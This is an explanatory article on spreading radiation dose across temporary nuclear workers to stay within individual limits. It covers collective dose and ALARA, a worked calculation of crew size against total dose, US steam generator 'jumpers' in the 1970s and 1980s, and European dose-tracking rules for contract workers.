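# Spreading radiation dose across temporary workers to stay within individual limits

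## Dose limits, collective dose and the arithmetic of dividing a job

Dose spreading means dividing a job in a radioactive area among more workers so that none of them exceeds the legal individual dose limit. Nuclear power plants have relied on it for decades, mostly for maintenance and repair, and often with workers employed by contractors rather than by the plant's operator. The total dose across all the workers stays the same at best and often rises.

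### A few minutes inside a steam generator

The clearest example comes from the steam generators of pressurised-water reactors. A steam generator is a tall heat exchanger in which hot, radioactive water from the reactor runs through thousands of thin tubes and boils clean water on the other side. Before anyone can inspect or repair the tubes during a shutdown, a worker has to block the large pipe that connects the generator to the reactor. Galassi (2003), in *They're called jumpers and they go where no one else will*, described how a worker puts on two sets of protective clothing and a hooded plastic suit, dives head first through a narrow manway into the channel head (a hot, bowl-shaped chamber about half the size of a Volkswagen bus) and assembles a three-piece dam over a 42-inch opening.

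Five minutes in that chamber can give the worker 1 rem of radiation, which is 10 millisieverts (mSv). US law allows 5 rem a year, and most plants at the time allowed half of that. At the rate Galassi reported, the worker would reach the plant's limit in about twelve minutes and the legal limit in twenty-five.

People who do this work are informally called "jumpers". They travel from plant to plant in the spring and autumn, when reactors shut down for refuelling, and must stop after three or four jobs in a year because they have used up their dose allowance. Installing the dam takes one short visit, but repairing the tubes by hand takes much longer. *Nuclear Janitors Risk Health and Safety* (Christy, 1984) reported that a difficult repair often needed many jumpers, because each could stay only a few minutes before reaching the maximum dose. The two standard repairs were plugging, which seals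 off a damaged tube, and sleeving, which lines it. Hinson's *Exposure Control During High Maintenance Jobs*, a 1991 paper from the US nuclear regulator, reported that dose rates in the channel head during such work could exceed 10 rem (100 mSv) an hour. Rates vary considerably between plants, and some operators have measured 15 to 20 mSv an hour in the same space.

### Dose and the two kinds of harm

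In radiation protection, dose means the energy that radiation deposits in the body, weighted for how harmful that type of radiation is and how sensitive the exposed organs are. The weighting lets a safety officer add an exposure of the lungs to an exposure of the whole body. The international unit is the sievert (Sv), equal to 1,000 millisieverts (mSv). The United States still uses an older unit, the rem, and 100 rem equal 1 Sv.

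Radiation does harm in two ways. The first is tissue damage, in which a large dose within a short time kills so many cells that tissue fails and the person falls ill within hours or weeks. These effects do not occur below certain threshold doses. *Instruction Concerning Risks from Occupational Radiation Exposure*, a July 1981 guide for training workers from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), put the start of observable effects at around 100 rem (1 Sv) to the whole body in a few hours. It estimated that 450 rem within an hour would kill about half of adults within 60 days without medical treatment.

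Cancer, by contrast, occurs by chance and appears years later, if at all. A larger dose makes the disease more likely but not more severe. The 1981 guide compared this to a thousand people each drawing one card from a full deck. About 20 of them will get the ace of spades, but nobody can predict which 20. Inherited damage is in principle the same kind of effect, although researchers have not found a clear excess of it in any exposed human population.

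Studies cannot reliably measure the cancer risk from doses below about 100 rem, the 1981 guide explained, because the effect is small beside the ordinary variation in cancer rates. Regulators therefore extrapolate from higher doses down to zero using the linear no-threshold model (LNT), which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, with no safe level. This was one of the assumptions behind the current US limits, which date from 1991, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, a proposed rule of July 2026. For tissue effects, the assumption was that they would not occur if every worker's dose stayed below the threshold.

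Scientists dispute whether LNT holds at the doses nuclear workers receive. If each extra millisievert adds the same risk whoever receives it, dividing a dose among many people does not change the expected number of cancers. If there were a safe threshold, a plant could eliminate the cancer risk by dividing a job among enough workers to keep each one's dose below it.

### Limits on the person

Most countries base their radiation law on recommendations from the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent charity. *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* rests on three principles. Any decision that changes people's exposure should do more good than harm. Those responsible should keep exposure as low as reasonably achievable. No individual's total dose from regulated sources, apart from medical treatment, should exceed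 a fixed limit.

The individual dose limits for workers now stand as follows.

| | Most in any one year | Most over five years |
|---|---|---|
| ICRP recommendation | 50 mSv | 100 mSv (an average of 20 mSv a year) |
| United States | 50 mSv (5 rem) | no separate limit |
| Japan | 50 mSv | 100 mSv |

Japan and the United States both limit a worker's dose to 50 mSv a year, but Japan also limits the total to 100 mSv over each five-year period. A worker in Japan who receives 50 mSv in the first year can therefore receive only 50 mSv more over the other four. In the United States the count restarts each January, so a worker could lawfully accumulate 250 mSv over the same five years.

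The Code of Federal Regulations' *Occupational Dose Limits* requires an operator to subtract from a worker's annual allowance any dose the worker has already received that year in anyone else's employment. On paper, this prevents a worker from getting a new allowance with each new employer. The rule matters most for transient workers, such as jumpers, who work at more than one plant in the same year. In exceptional cases, US law also lets an operator authorise a "planned special exposure", which is counted separately from the ordinary limit and can add up to 5 rem in a year and 25 rem in a lifetime. This is allowed only where alternatives that might avoid the dose are unavailable or impractical. The operator must authorise the exposure in writing beforehand and tell the worker the estimated dose and its risks.

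### The total, and the duty to reduce it

Collective dose is the sum of the doses of everyone exposed, measured in person-sieverts or, in the United States, person-rem. The collective dose is 200 person-rem whether 100 workers receive 2 rem each or 200 workers receive 1 rem each. This sum measures harm only if each millisievert carries the same risk regardless of who receives it, as the linear no-threshold (LNT) model assumes.

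No limit like the one on individual dose applies to this sum. It is instead subject to ALARA, the duty to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" even when everyone is below the limit. Under the ICRP's definition, the duty covers the likelihood of exposure, the number of people exposed and the size of their individual doses, taking economic and social factors into account. Dose spreading reduces individual doses but increases the number of people exposed. ICRPaedia's *Quotes from Publications on the System of Radiological Protection* reproduces ICRP text that describes dose reduction as a process "related" to the source of radiation, such as a power plant's reactor, while the limit concerns the total dose to an individual, such as a worker at the plant.

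In 1981 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) said that a plant is not applying ALARA when it spaces a worker's dose over a whole quarter instead of letting the worker reach the limit in the first week, or when it spreads a dose over more people. To apply ALARA, the plant had to reduce the time spent in the radiation or the amount of radiation in the workplace. In July 2026 the NRC proposed deleting ALARA from its regulations. The numerical limits would stay, as McDermott (2026) reported in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, although the proposal also includes a process for exceeding some annual limits within a multi-year cap.

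An obvious remedy would be a legal cap on each plant's collective dose. The NRC acknowledged the case for this in 1981, noting that a plant can meet individual limits simply by hiring more people, whereas a cap of, say, 100 person-rem a year would force it to cut radiation levels or working time. It nevertheless thought such caps impractical. A power reactor might reasonably need several hundred person-rem a year and a small industrial radiography firm only a few. Even among radiography firms, collective doses in 1977 ranged from under 1 person-rem to 401. Setting a separate cap for each site would require predicting the next year's repairs, which plants generally could not do. These are objections to setting a cap in advance by regulation, and they do not rebut the point that the individual limit does nothing to hold down the total dose.

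### The arithmetic

The effect of dividing a job depends on three quantities. Let *W* be the dose from the work itself, which is the dose rate in the work area multiplied by the hours of work. Let *L* be the maximum dose each worker may receive on this job. Let *a* be the entry overhead, the dose each extra worker receives while getting to and from the job and handing it over.

Each worker then has *L* − *a* left for the repair, so the number of workers needed is

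*n* = *W* / (*L* − *a*), rounded up to a whole number.

Everyone pays the overhead once, so the collective dose is

*C* = *W* + *n* × *a*.

Suppose a repair needs ten hours in a field of 100 mSv an hour, so that *W* is 1,000 mSv, and each entry adds an overhead of 1 mSv. That overhead is plausible because dose rates on the platform outside a steam generator can reach about 10 mSv an hour, and six minutes there would give a worker 1 mSv. All the figures below are for this hypothetical job.

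| Allowance per worker (*L*) | Working time each | Workers (*n*) | Collective dose (*C*) | Added risk of fatal cancer per worker | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mSv | about 11 minutes | 53 | 1,053 mSv | 1 in 1,000 | 0.053 |
| 10 mSv | about 5 minutes | 112 | 1,112 mSv | 1 in 2,000 | 0.056 |
| 5 mSv | about 2½ minutes | 250 | 1,250 mSv | 1 in 4,000 | 0.063 |
| 2 mSv | 36 seconds | 1,000 | 2,000 mSv | 1 in 10,000 | 0.100 |

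Further down the table, each worker's risk falls but the group's total risk rises. With an allowance of 20 mSv, one death is expected for every 19 such jobs, compared with one for every ten with an allowance of 2 mSv.

The overhead adds little to the collective dose when each worker's allowance is large, but adds much more as the allowance shrinks. Leaving aside rounding, the two formulas combine into *C* = *W* × *L* / (*L* − *a*), so the proportional increase depends only on the ratio of the overhead to the allowance. At 20 mSv the overhead takes a twentieth of each person's allowance, and halving the allowance to 10 mSv adds only 59 mSv to the collective dose. Cutting it from 5 to 2 mSv adds 750 mSv. At 2 mSv, getting in and out uses half of every allowance, and the collective dose is double what the repair requires. As the allowance approaches 1 mSv, the crew grows without bound because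 each worker has almost no time left for the repair. A shielded waiting area or a quicker handover could reduce the overhead. If it fell from 1 mSv to 0.5, the job at 2 mSv each would need 667 workers and a collective dose of about 1,330 mSv.

In 1981 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission used the term "nonproductive" for the dose that workers receive while approaching the job, finding their bearings and withdrawing. It warned that this dose could become very large with several changes of crew.

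The deaths in the last column are the collective dose multiplied by 5% per sievert. The ICRP gives around 5% per sievert for the combined harm from cancer and heritable effects, and the table simplifies by treating all of it as fatal cancer. Older estimates were lower. In 1981 the NRC used a figure of about 3 extra cancers for every 10,000 people who received 1 rem each, with roughly half of them fatal, or about 1.5% fatal cancers per sievert. Using that coefficient instead would shrink every entry in the column by the same factor, so the comparison between rows would not change. The ICRP recommends collective dose for this kind of comparison between ways of doing a job, and advises against using it to project deaths, especially from trivial doses to large numbers of people. The bottom row, with a thousand people at 2 mSv each, is the closest to that case.

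Real repairs could involve far larger doses than this example. According to Hinson, sleeving the tubes at San Onofre 1 in California in 1980 and 1981 gave workers a collective dose of nearly 3,500 person-rem (35 person-sieverts), about six times the initial estimate. At 5 rem each, that dose would use up the annual allowance of 700 people.

### What dividing the dose achieves

A single worker who did the whole job in the table and took 1,000 mSv in one shift would reach the level where acute effects begin, and could fall ill within hours. Fifty-three workers receiving just under 20 mSv each would be far below that level. Dividing the dose therefore prevents tissue effects entirely, because they have a threshold, whereas cancer risk under LNT does not.

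The single worker would probably also face a higher cancer risk than 5%. The ICRP's estimate for low doses already assumes that, for solid tumours, a given amount of radiation does half as much damage when it arrives in small amounts or slowly as it does in one large burst. Replacing one heavily exposed person with a few dozen lightly exposed ones therefore lowers the expected number of cancers somewhat, even on the ICRP's assumptions. Dividing the job further brings no such gain, because the model is a straight line from 20 mSv downwards and only the overhead changes.

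Fairness is a separate reason to limit each person's dose. An added risk of 1 in 1,000 for each of 53 people is easier to defend than one of 1 in 20 for a single person, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. The NRC set the 1991 US limit so that a radiation worker's risk of dying from an occupational cancer would roughly equal the risk of death on the job in industries without radiation. A limit with that purpose has to apply to each person's dose across jobs, because a low average across the workforce does not protect a specialist who takes the highest-dose job at every shutdown.

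Some division of the work would happen even without a dose limit, since the channel head is cramped and stiflingly hot, the parts are heavy, and few people could work there for hours. The limit also gives workers their own reason to share the work, because a jumper who reaches the yearly maximum early loses the rest of the season's income.

### What it leaves in place

In 1981 the NRC told workers that using extra workers is a good way to reduce risk for the individual but not for the group. If 30 people do a job instead of 10 and the collective dose is the same, the expected number of cancers is the same, and the nonproductive dose can make it higher. Christy reported that the US Environmental Protection Agency had criticised the industry for distributing exposure more widely instead of lowering the total.

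The extra harm would be very hard to detect. The NRC estimated in 1981 that about a quarter of adults develop cancer in their lifetime. Among the thousand workers in the bottom row of the table, that means around 250 cancers with or without the job, and the repair adds a tenth of one expected death. A plant could repeat such jobs for years without any of its workers or their doctors being able to trace a case to the work, while the individual dose records showed every worker under the limit.

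Collective dose is a rough measure of harm because the harm also depends on who receives the dose. The 1981 guide noted that younger workers face a higher risk from the same exposure, in part because they have more years ahead for a cancer to develop. Christy described the jumpers of that period as mostly men in their mid-twenties. If a plant shifts dose from older permanent staff to younger temporary workers, the expected harm can rise even when the collective dose does not.

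The formula also makes the practice look better than it is, because it holds *W* fixed and so assumes that every worker is equally quick. Galassi found that jumpers trained for about a week on a full-scale model before each job and timed one another with stopwatches. If a jumper fitted a dam badly, somebody else had to go in and fix it. The jumper Jo Brasseaux told her, "You don't want that other person to suck up your dose." Every slow or failed entry adds to the dose the repair requires, and the more people a plant needs, the more it has to rely on less skilled workers. Hinson advised plants to use skilled workers for difficult jobs, and as few people as the job allows.

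## Steam generator repairs in the United States in the 1970s and 1980s

US nuclear companies were hiring people for short periods of high-dose work before power reactors came to depend on the practice. Nuclear Fuel Services, which recovered uranium and plutonium from used reactor fuel at West Valley, New York, had about 200 full-time employees. In 1971 it also hired 991 temporary workers, as Gambini reported in *Cancer plagues West Valley nuke workers* (2021). The industry called them "sponges". They did simple jobs, such as changing light bulbs and burying low-level waste. Gambini quotes Robert Gillette's 1974 report in *Science*, according to which they at times outnumbered the operating staff ten to one. Gillette also reported that two contractors recruited heavily among moonlighters, students and seasonal workers from nearby car factories.

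The West Valley plant shut in 1972. Over the next few years, power reactors began to need far more of the same kind of labour.

### Corroding tubes

Corrosion was the main reason for steam generator repairs at pressurised-water reactors. Plants had to inspect the tubes often and plug the damaged ones, which left less surface to transfer heat and reduced electricity output. Hoenes, Mueller and McCormack (1980), in *Radiological Assessment of Steam Generator Removal and Replacement*, wrote that the economic and dose problems had become severe enough for some companies to replace their steam generators. Radioactive material from the reactor water settles on the generator's inner surfaces, so the channel head stays dangerous after the reactor has shut down.

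Doses rose as the plants aged. Baum and Dionne (1983), in *Dose Reduction at Nuclear Power Plants*, reported doses of 61, 268, 322 and 434 person-rem over four successive refuelling shutdowns at one pressurised-water reactor. Steam generator work accounted for most of the increase. Across all US nuclear plants, the collective dose rose from about 1,250 person-rem in 1969 to nearly 54,000 in 1980. Baum and Dionne attributed this mainly to the growth in nuclear generation and secondly to the plants' age. On their figures, electricity output grew about 23-fold and the dose about 43-fold, so the dose per unit of electricity nearly doubled.

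### Up to 12 rem in a year

Individual dose limits were looser than today's 5 rem a year. Federal rules at the time allowed a worker to receive 3 rem (30 mSv) in a calendar quarter, as long as the worker's lifetime total did not exceed 5 rem for every year of age past 18 (Cochran and Tamplin, 1975, *Radiation Protection Guides for Whole Body and Gonad Exposure of Radiation Workers*).

No separate annual limit applied, so a worker with enough lifetime allowance could take 3 rem each quarter, or 12 rem a year. Someone who started at 25 with no earlier exposure had 35 rem available. At 12 rem a year, that worker would reach the cumulative limit at 30, with 60 rem, and could then receive only 5 rem a year. Someone who started at 18 had no such reserve. Newcomers in their mid-twenties therefore had a large allowance that a permanent employee of the same age might already have used.

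Cochran and Tamplin wrote for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that was petitioning the government for lower limits. They estimated that receiving 5 rem a year from age 18 to 65 would add between 1 in 40 and 1 in 16 to a worker's risk of fatal cancer. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, had already rejected a general reduction. It argued in January 1975 that lower limits would oblige plants to employ additional workers to share the dose, which "could even result in a net increase in total man-rems".

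The petition proposed a limit of 0.5 rem a year for younger workers and would have let older ones continue to receive up to 3 rem a quarter. The age threshold would be at least 45. Only about 12% of the workers with measurable doses in 1973 had received more than 2 rem, and Cochran and Tamplin expected that workers over 45 could fill the jobs with these higher doses. They did not show that enough older workers had the necessary skills, and the Commission had warned that welders and pipefitters were already scarce.

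### A thousand jumpers at San Onofre

San Onofre 1 in California shut down in April 1980 with corrosion in its three steam generators. Its operator, Southern California Edison, planned to sleeve about 7,500 of the 11,382 tubes, according to a memorandum by an NRC project manager, Nowicki (1980).

The contractor Atlantic Nuclear Services placed newspaper advertisements offering $500 a week with no experience necessary. Matthews (1981), in *Friends Say They Have That Certain Glow*, interviewed several of the people who answered. They took a basic skills test and a physical examination, attended classes on radiation, and trained for a day on their assigned task. Buses took them to the plant, where about 150 at a time waited in two trailers until somebody called their names over an intercom. Inside the generator, they squatted under rows of tube ends while someone told them through headphones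 which tube to work on. Most spent between five and ten minutes there before they were "burned out", meaning they had reached the maximum dose the company allowed.

That usually ended the job and the pay, so workers had a reason to prolong the wait. One told Matthews that he had bribed a supervisor to pass over his name and had tried to break equipment. He stayed thirteen days, earned $1,480 and spent about half an hour inside the generator, or roughly $50 for each minute inside.

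The jumpers said that tools kept breaking and that some sleeves would not go all the way into the tubes. A worker who inspected the soldered joints told NRC investigators that half of them had failed. In March 1981 the engineers gave up soldering and began fixing the sleeves mechanically. The company replied that it had inspected the work thoroughly and that only about 10% of the tubes had needed plugs, while the jumpers put the figure closer to 20%. The jumpers were testifying against the licensing of two more reactors at the site. Matthews did not report what the NRC's investigation found.

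The evidence for the dose overrun does not depend on their testimony. In 1980 the company forecast about 1,000 person-rem for the repair and 250 for inspection and the removal of sample tubes. The actual total was nearly 3,500 person-rem, almost three times the combined forecast and about six times the lower estimate that Hinson used.

With a limit of 3 rem a quarter, 1,250 person-rem would use up the quarterly allowance of about 420 people, and 3,500 that of about 1,170. Matthews put the number of jumpers at more than a thousand. The match is only rough, because permanent staff took some of the dose and some jumpers may have worked in two quarters. But it shows how the plant could have such an overrun without exceeding anyone's limit, as long as it could keep recruiting people through advertisements.

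### Replacing the generators at Surry

A plant could instead replace the corroded generators. Replacement involves a large dose once, but it removes a source of radiation and the need for repeated repairs. Virginia Electric and Power Company did this first, at its Surry 2 reactor in 1979. Hoenes and colleagues estimated that workers replacing one generator at a typical plant would receive a collective dose of 800 to 1,560 person-rem, which they meant as an upper bound. Fitting new tubes inside the old generator would result in about 2,300 person-rem.

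More than 1,000 workers reported on the first day at Surry. The company had hired double crews for many operations in case one crew could not finish a task, and the second crews spent most of their time inside the reactor building. At least 50 observers from the NRC, the company and other utilities also came. Hoenes and colleagues warned that with so many people to process, workers might have to wait in a radiation area for the rest of their crew. All this added to the nonproductive dose, as did some protective measures. In some cases, workers received more dose while building an enclosure to contain radioactive dust than during the cutting itself.

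Training so many people was difficult too. Many had never worked near radiation, and some took the safety course straight after another session, when they were too tired to absorb it. The plant used mock-ups for practice and later added discussion sessions for groups of 20 to 25 contract workers. Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors attended a two-and-a-half-hour discussion session in March 1979.

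Hoenes and colleagues thought that later replacements would need fewer double crews. They recommended briefing each crew just before it went in and keeping backup crews outside the reactor building.

### How many temporary workers there were

Christy cited a study from Clark University in Massachusetts, which found that the number of temporary workers at nuclear power plants rose from about 2,000 in 1972 to 23,000 in 1976, and that their share of all nuclear workers' dose rose from 24% to 47%. The number of commercial reactors grew from 18 to 53 over the same period, according to *Occupational Radiation Exposure at Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors 1983* (Brooks 1985), an annual report for the NRC. That growth explains only part of the rise, since the number of temporary workers per reactor roughly quadrupled, from about 110 to about 430.

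The study was almost certainly a 1981 monograph by Mary Melville. Meinhold, who was head of safety at Brookhaven National Laboratory and a member of the ICRP's main commission, reviewed the monograph under the same title, *The Temporary Worker in the Nuclear Power Industry*, and called its view of the technical issues distorted. Meinhold objected that Melville had used an unpublished method to arrive at a 1976 count of "temporary workers" that was 18 times the NRC's count of "transient workers".

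Most of that gap probably comes from the definitions. Brooks gave 1,257 transient workers for 1976, and 18 times that is about 22,600, close to the Clark figure. The NRC counted workers as transient only if they began and ended jobs at two or more licensed plants within one calendar quarter. This excluded a temporary worker who spent two weeks at San Onofre and went home. The NRC's files also show about 35,300 people finishing a period of work at a nuclear plant in 1976, so 23,000 temporary workers is believable. Christy used the number as a count of jumpers, for which it is less reliable because many temporary workers never entered a steam generator.

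Melville recommended lower dose limits for temporary workers and a "sliding quarter", which would have applied the quarterly limit to any 13 consecutive weeks. Meinhold thought she had not made a strong case for either, but the sliding quarter would have closed an obvious gap. The dose count restarted at zero each calendar quarter, so a worker could lawfully receive 3 rem on 31 March and another 3 rem on 1 April.

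### Doses received elsewhere

A plant could enforce the quarterly limit and the lifetime formula only if it knew what dose a new worker had already received elsewhere. Christy reported that in 1984 only the jumpers were responsible for disclosing that dose, and they could lose work by admitting to a high one. NRC records showed that some jumpers worked at five plants in a year. Brooks found people who had worked for six operators in one quarter.

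Since 1969 plants had sent the federal regulator a report on each monitored worker who left, and by the end of 1983 it held about 1,040,000 records on some 280,000 people. But the reports came after the work was over, and when Brooks finished the manuscript in October 1984, the NRC had not yet entered all the 1982 reports into its computer. A plant therefore could not use these records to find out quickly whether a jumper had any dose allowance left.

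In 1982 the Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's trade association, proposed a shared computer system that would have let plants check temporary workers' radiation records. It would have cost about $150,000, and as few as five utilities could have run it. By comparison, the San Onofre repair cost $67 million. When the Forum surveyed the utilities, too few were willing to take part for the system to be useful, and 13 companies, about a third of the total, refused to commit any money.

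The gap seems to have caused few detectable breaches. Brooks reported fewer than two cases a year of someone exceeding 3 rem in a quarter by working at more than one plant, and in some of those the first plant had revised its dose figure upwards after the worker left. A few more may have escaped notice because plants sometimes reported one dose for a period spanning two quarters. The method also relied on plants recording the right identity, and one San Onofre jumper told Matthews that he never showed identification when he applied. Still, most transient workers were well below the limit, and those who moved between plants within a quarter in 1982 averaged 0.40 rem.

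### Correcting for people counted more than once

The movement of workers also distorted the NRC's published statistics. Each plant reported only the dose a worker received there, so someone who took 2 rem at each of three plants appeared as three workers with 2 rem each instead of one with 6 rem. To correct this, the NRC used the reports on departing workers to find people who had worked at several plants in the year, added up their doses and counted each person once. Brooks gave the corrected figures for 1982.

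| | As the plants reported | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Workers with a measurable dose | 84,404 | 79,697 |
| Workers above 5 rem | 74 | 125 |
| Average measurable dose | 0.66 rem | 0.71 rem |

The correction leaves the collective dose about the same and changes the average only slightly. It matters much more for the highest doses, because the uncorrected reports missed 51 of the 125 people who had received more than 5 rem. Those doses could be legal under the rules of the time.

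Transient workers who worked for more operators tended to receive higher doses. In 1982, those employed by two operators averaged 0.99 rem for the year, those employed by three averaged 1.27 rem, and those employed by four or more averaged 1.47 rem, about twice the average for all workers.

Correcting for workers counted more than once became more important later, although the US collective dose had fallen steeply by then. In *Occupational Radiation Exposure at Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors and Other Facilities 1995*, Thomas and Hagemeyer (1997) identified 17,153 people who had completed work for two or more licensed operators in 1995. Counting each of them once raised the average measurable dose by nearly a quarter, from 0.26 to 0.32 rem.

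### The dispute over spreading the dose

The industry defended the practice by saying that jumpers were volunteers who earned good money and stayed within the legal limits. A spokesman for Atlantic Nuclear Services told Christy that its recruits ranged from college professors to bartenders, and that many wanted extra money for a holiday or to get through a gap between jobs. The main electrical workers' union supported the limits. The risk to each person was also small by official estimates. Brooks put the added risk of fatal cancer at about 1 in 10,000 for the average worker in 1983 and about 1 in 1,000 for those with the highest doses, 8 or 9 rem. That meant about ten extra deaths across the whole workforce, compared with some 15,000 deaths from cancers that would occur anyway. The ICRP's present coefficient of 5% per sievert would give about 28 extra deaths.

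How freely the workers chose depends partly on what they knew about the risks. Atlantic Nuclear Services showed recruits a training film that compared the radiation with eating charcoal-broiled steaks, smoking cigarettes or driving on a freeway. Jerry Archuleta of the Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers Union rejected such comparisons because, he said, researchers did not know the effects of low doses. One recruit said he knew he was taking a risk but thought it would be all right because he would not do it again. Others did go back, and J. Samuel Walker, the NRC's historian, told Gambini that repeated hiring was particularly troubling when the same temporary workers received high doses each time.

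The critics also objected to the total dose, arguing that utilities met the individual limits only by exposing more people. Official figures partly support this. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the number of workers with measurable doses rose by about 40% in 1979 and the collective dose by 25%, so the average dose fell. By 1983 there were 85,600 such workers, a third more than in 1979, and the collective dose had risen by another 42%, to 56,500 person-rem. The average dose was almost unchanged, at 0.66 rem in 1983 compared with 0.62 in 1979. New reactors account for some of the increase in collective dose, but the dose per reactor also rose, from about 590 person-rem to 753.

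These figures cannot show how much of the increase came from spreading, because ageing plants needed more repairs and would have had higher doses anyway. There is better evidence that plants could have avoided some of the increase. Baum and Dionne cited engineering changes that cost less than $1,000 per person-rem avoided, the value that cost-benefit studies usually placed on the harm from each person-rem.

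According to the preface to Brooks's report, NRC staff used the exposure data to check for methods that reduced individual doses but increased the total, and to consider whether limits on the collective dose were needed.

Robots could reduce the number of people needed for repairs. Duke Power, a utility in North Carolina, said it had already used them to cut its collective dose significantly. In 1984 the reactor manufacturer Babcock and Wilcox was about to test a machine at roughly 15 plants that could inspect and repair a steam generator without anyone going inside. Christy thought large utilities might be able to justify the cost, but that small and medium-sized ones might still find it cheaper to hire jumpers.

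## European rules for contract workers: dose records and limits scaled to the contract

US plants in the 1970s and 1980s recruited many of their jumpers for a single shutdown. Électricité de France (EDF), which runs France's power reactors, buys most of its heavy maintenance from contractors, and many of their employees move from plant to plant. Three sets of rules now deal with problems in this arrangement. The first makes a worker's dose record follow the worker. The second keeps people on temporary contracts out of the most radioactive areas, and the third requires an employer to offer more work to a temporary worker whose dose was too high for the length of the contract.

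### Contractors in French reactors

Left-wing and Green members of the French parliament tabled a bill in July 2026, *Proposition de loi visant à améliorer le statut* (Cadalen, Laisney and colleagues, 2026), that drew on a 2018 parliamentary inquiry. The inquiry found that contractors employed about 160,000 of the nearly 220,000 people in the French nuclear industry. Around 30% of these workers stayed at one site, doing routine jobs such as cleaning, scaffolding and laundry. The rest travelled, mostly to work on reactor shutdowns. During a shutdown or a steam generator replacement, contractors' staff could outnumber EDF's by two to one.

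Operators usually justify contracting by saying they need rare skills for temporary work. This reasonably describes many shutdown jobs, but it applies less well to laundry work.

The sociologist Annie Thébaud-Mony spent six years studying this system for *Nuclear Servitude* (2011), first published in French in 2000. She interviewed workers, company doctors, inspectors, union representatives and engineers, and analysed regulations and training courses. EDF used more than 1,000 contracting firms a year, with 20,000 to 30,000 workers. Outside workers outnumbered permanent maintenance employees by eight or nine to one and received 80% of the collective dose.

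Thébaud-Mony found that a contract worker's employment had come to depend on how much dose allowance the worker had left. A contractor needs people who can still enter the radiation area, so a worker who exceeds the limit may lose the job and has a reason to hide exposure. Cadalen and colleagues quote Thébaud-Mony as writing that employers penalised high doses and contamination with pay cuts, warnings and dismissals, which encouraged outside workers to conceal exposures and go without their dosimeters.

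The 80% share is widely repeated but old. In the mid-2000s ETUI-REHS, a research institute of the European trade unions, published an interview that said contractors' staff had received 80% of the industry's doses for about twenty years. The 2026 bill takes the same figure from Thébaud-Mony's work of 2000. It also quotes a former contract worker's letter to President Macron, which gives the share as 90% without a source.

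Neither figure shows that the average contract worker receives more than the average EDF employee. With eight or nine contract workers for each permanent one, contract workers would receive 89 or 90% of the total dose even if everyone received the same amount. A proper comparison would also include EDF staff who receive a dose in work other than maintenance.

Michel Bourguignon, then medical director of the French radiation protection office, told Le Quotidien du Médecin, in *Le suivi sanitaire des nomades du nucléaire se met en place*, that Thébaud-Mony's data were already out of date. He said two decrees of December 1999 had made real-time dose measurement compulsory for all nuclear workers. EDF was well advanced in this, he said, while the fuel company Cogema and the atomic research agency CEA were less so. He thought the study was worth repeating. Better measurement makes it harder to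 lose track of a worker's dose but does not change who receives it. I'MTech's *Nuclear energy*, an article featuring the researcher Stéphanie Tillement, repeated the 80% figure but added that the insecurity of the travelling "nomads" is not typical of all contractors' staff.

Average doses are now low. Monitored workers in the French nuclear sector received an average of 0.55 mSv in 2024, according to the French nuclear regulator's annual report, ASNR's *La radioprotection des travailleurs* (2025). Its companion summary, *Bilan 2024 de l'exposition professionnelle aux rayonnements ionisants* (2025), gives 89,732 monitored workers in the sector, 9% more than the year before. Multiplying the two gives a collective dose of about 49 person-sieverts. Across all sectors, including medicine and aviation, the collective dose rose by about 4% to 87.36 person-sieverts, mainly because of the nuclear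 sector. These figures don't separate contractors from other workers, so they can't be used to confirm or update the contractors' share.

There is little evidence on how the work has affected contractors' health. In *Cancer mortality among french nuclear contract workers*, Guerin, Richard and colleagues (2009) found that the workers had much lower mortality than the general population, although deaths from cancer rose with exposure.

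### A dose record that follows the worker

European law limits the total dose a person receives from all regulated activities. In 1996 it reduced the limit from 50 mSv a year to 100 mSv over five years, with no more than 50 mSv in any single year. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission concerning the implementation of Council Directive 96/29/Euratom* (1998) explains that countries could instead choose a simpler limit of 20 mSv a year. France did so, and its limit is 20 mSv over any twelve consecutive months, according to *Article R4451-6 du Code du travail* (2024), a page explaining the labour code from OPPBTP, a French construction safety body.

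The US experience had shown that such a limit depends on plants knowing a travelling worker's earlier doses. In December 1990, European Directive 90/641/Euratom addressed this problem for "outside workers", people who work temporarily in a plant's controlled area, where radiation requires special precautions, but are not employed by the operator. The directive entitled them to protection equivalent to that of permanent staff and required countries to monitor them through a network, an individual document or both.

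In many countries the document is a radiation passbook, which the worker carries from site to site. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Information and Regulatory Issues for the Management of International Outside Workers* (2013) describes a model passbook that HERCA, a network of regulators from 31 European countries, approved in May 2012. It has eight sections, and a different party is responsible for each kind of entry:

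1. The body that issues the passbook records the worker's identity and official dose up to that date, along with general information that a foreign plant might need.
2. The employer enters its own details, an approved doctor records the worker's medical fitness, and whoever provides radiation protection training records that.
3. When the worker finishes at a plant, the operator adds an estimate of the dose received there.

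The estimate is necessary because a laboratory reads the official dosimeter, which is usually passive, only every one to three months. Most outside workers also wear an electronic dosimeter that shows a running total. Suppose a worker has an official dose of 9 mSv up to the end of March and receives 6 mSv at another plant in April. When the worker arrives at a third plant in early May, the official record may still show 9 mSv, which would leave 11 mSv of a 20 mSv limit. With the April estimate in the passbook, the third plant can see that only 5 mSv remains.

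Directive 2013/59/Euratom later replaced the 1990 directive and four others, according to *Instruction n° DGT/ASN/2018/229 du 2 octobre 2018*, which the Direction générale du travail and Autorité de sûreté nucléaire issued to French inspectors. The new directive's drafters wanted each country to have a data system for individual monitoring, which in practice meant an electronic one. France collects its workers' results in a national database called SISERI, and Japan also has a central dose register.

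The operator and the worker's employer are each responsible for part of the worker's protection. Under the draft that the Nuclear Energy Agency examined, the operator was responsible for protection specific to the task and workplace. It had to check the worker's medical fitness and specific training, and ensure that the worker had protective equipment and suitable dosimeters and that doses were measured in real time. Under the model passbook, the employer's doctor or health service is responsible for medical surveillance, and the contract between the two companies settles the details. In France, the labour code also requires the employer to estimate a worker's likely twelve-month dose before posting them to the job.

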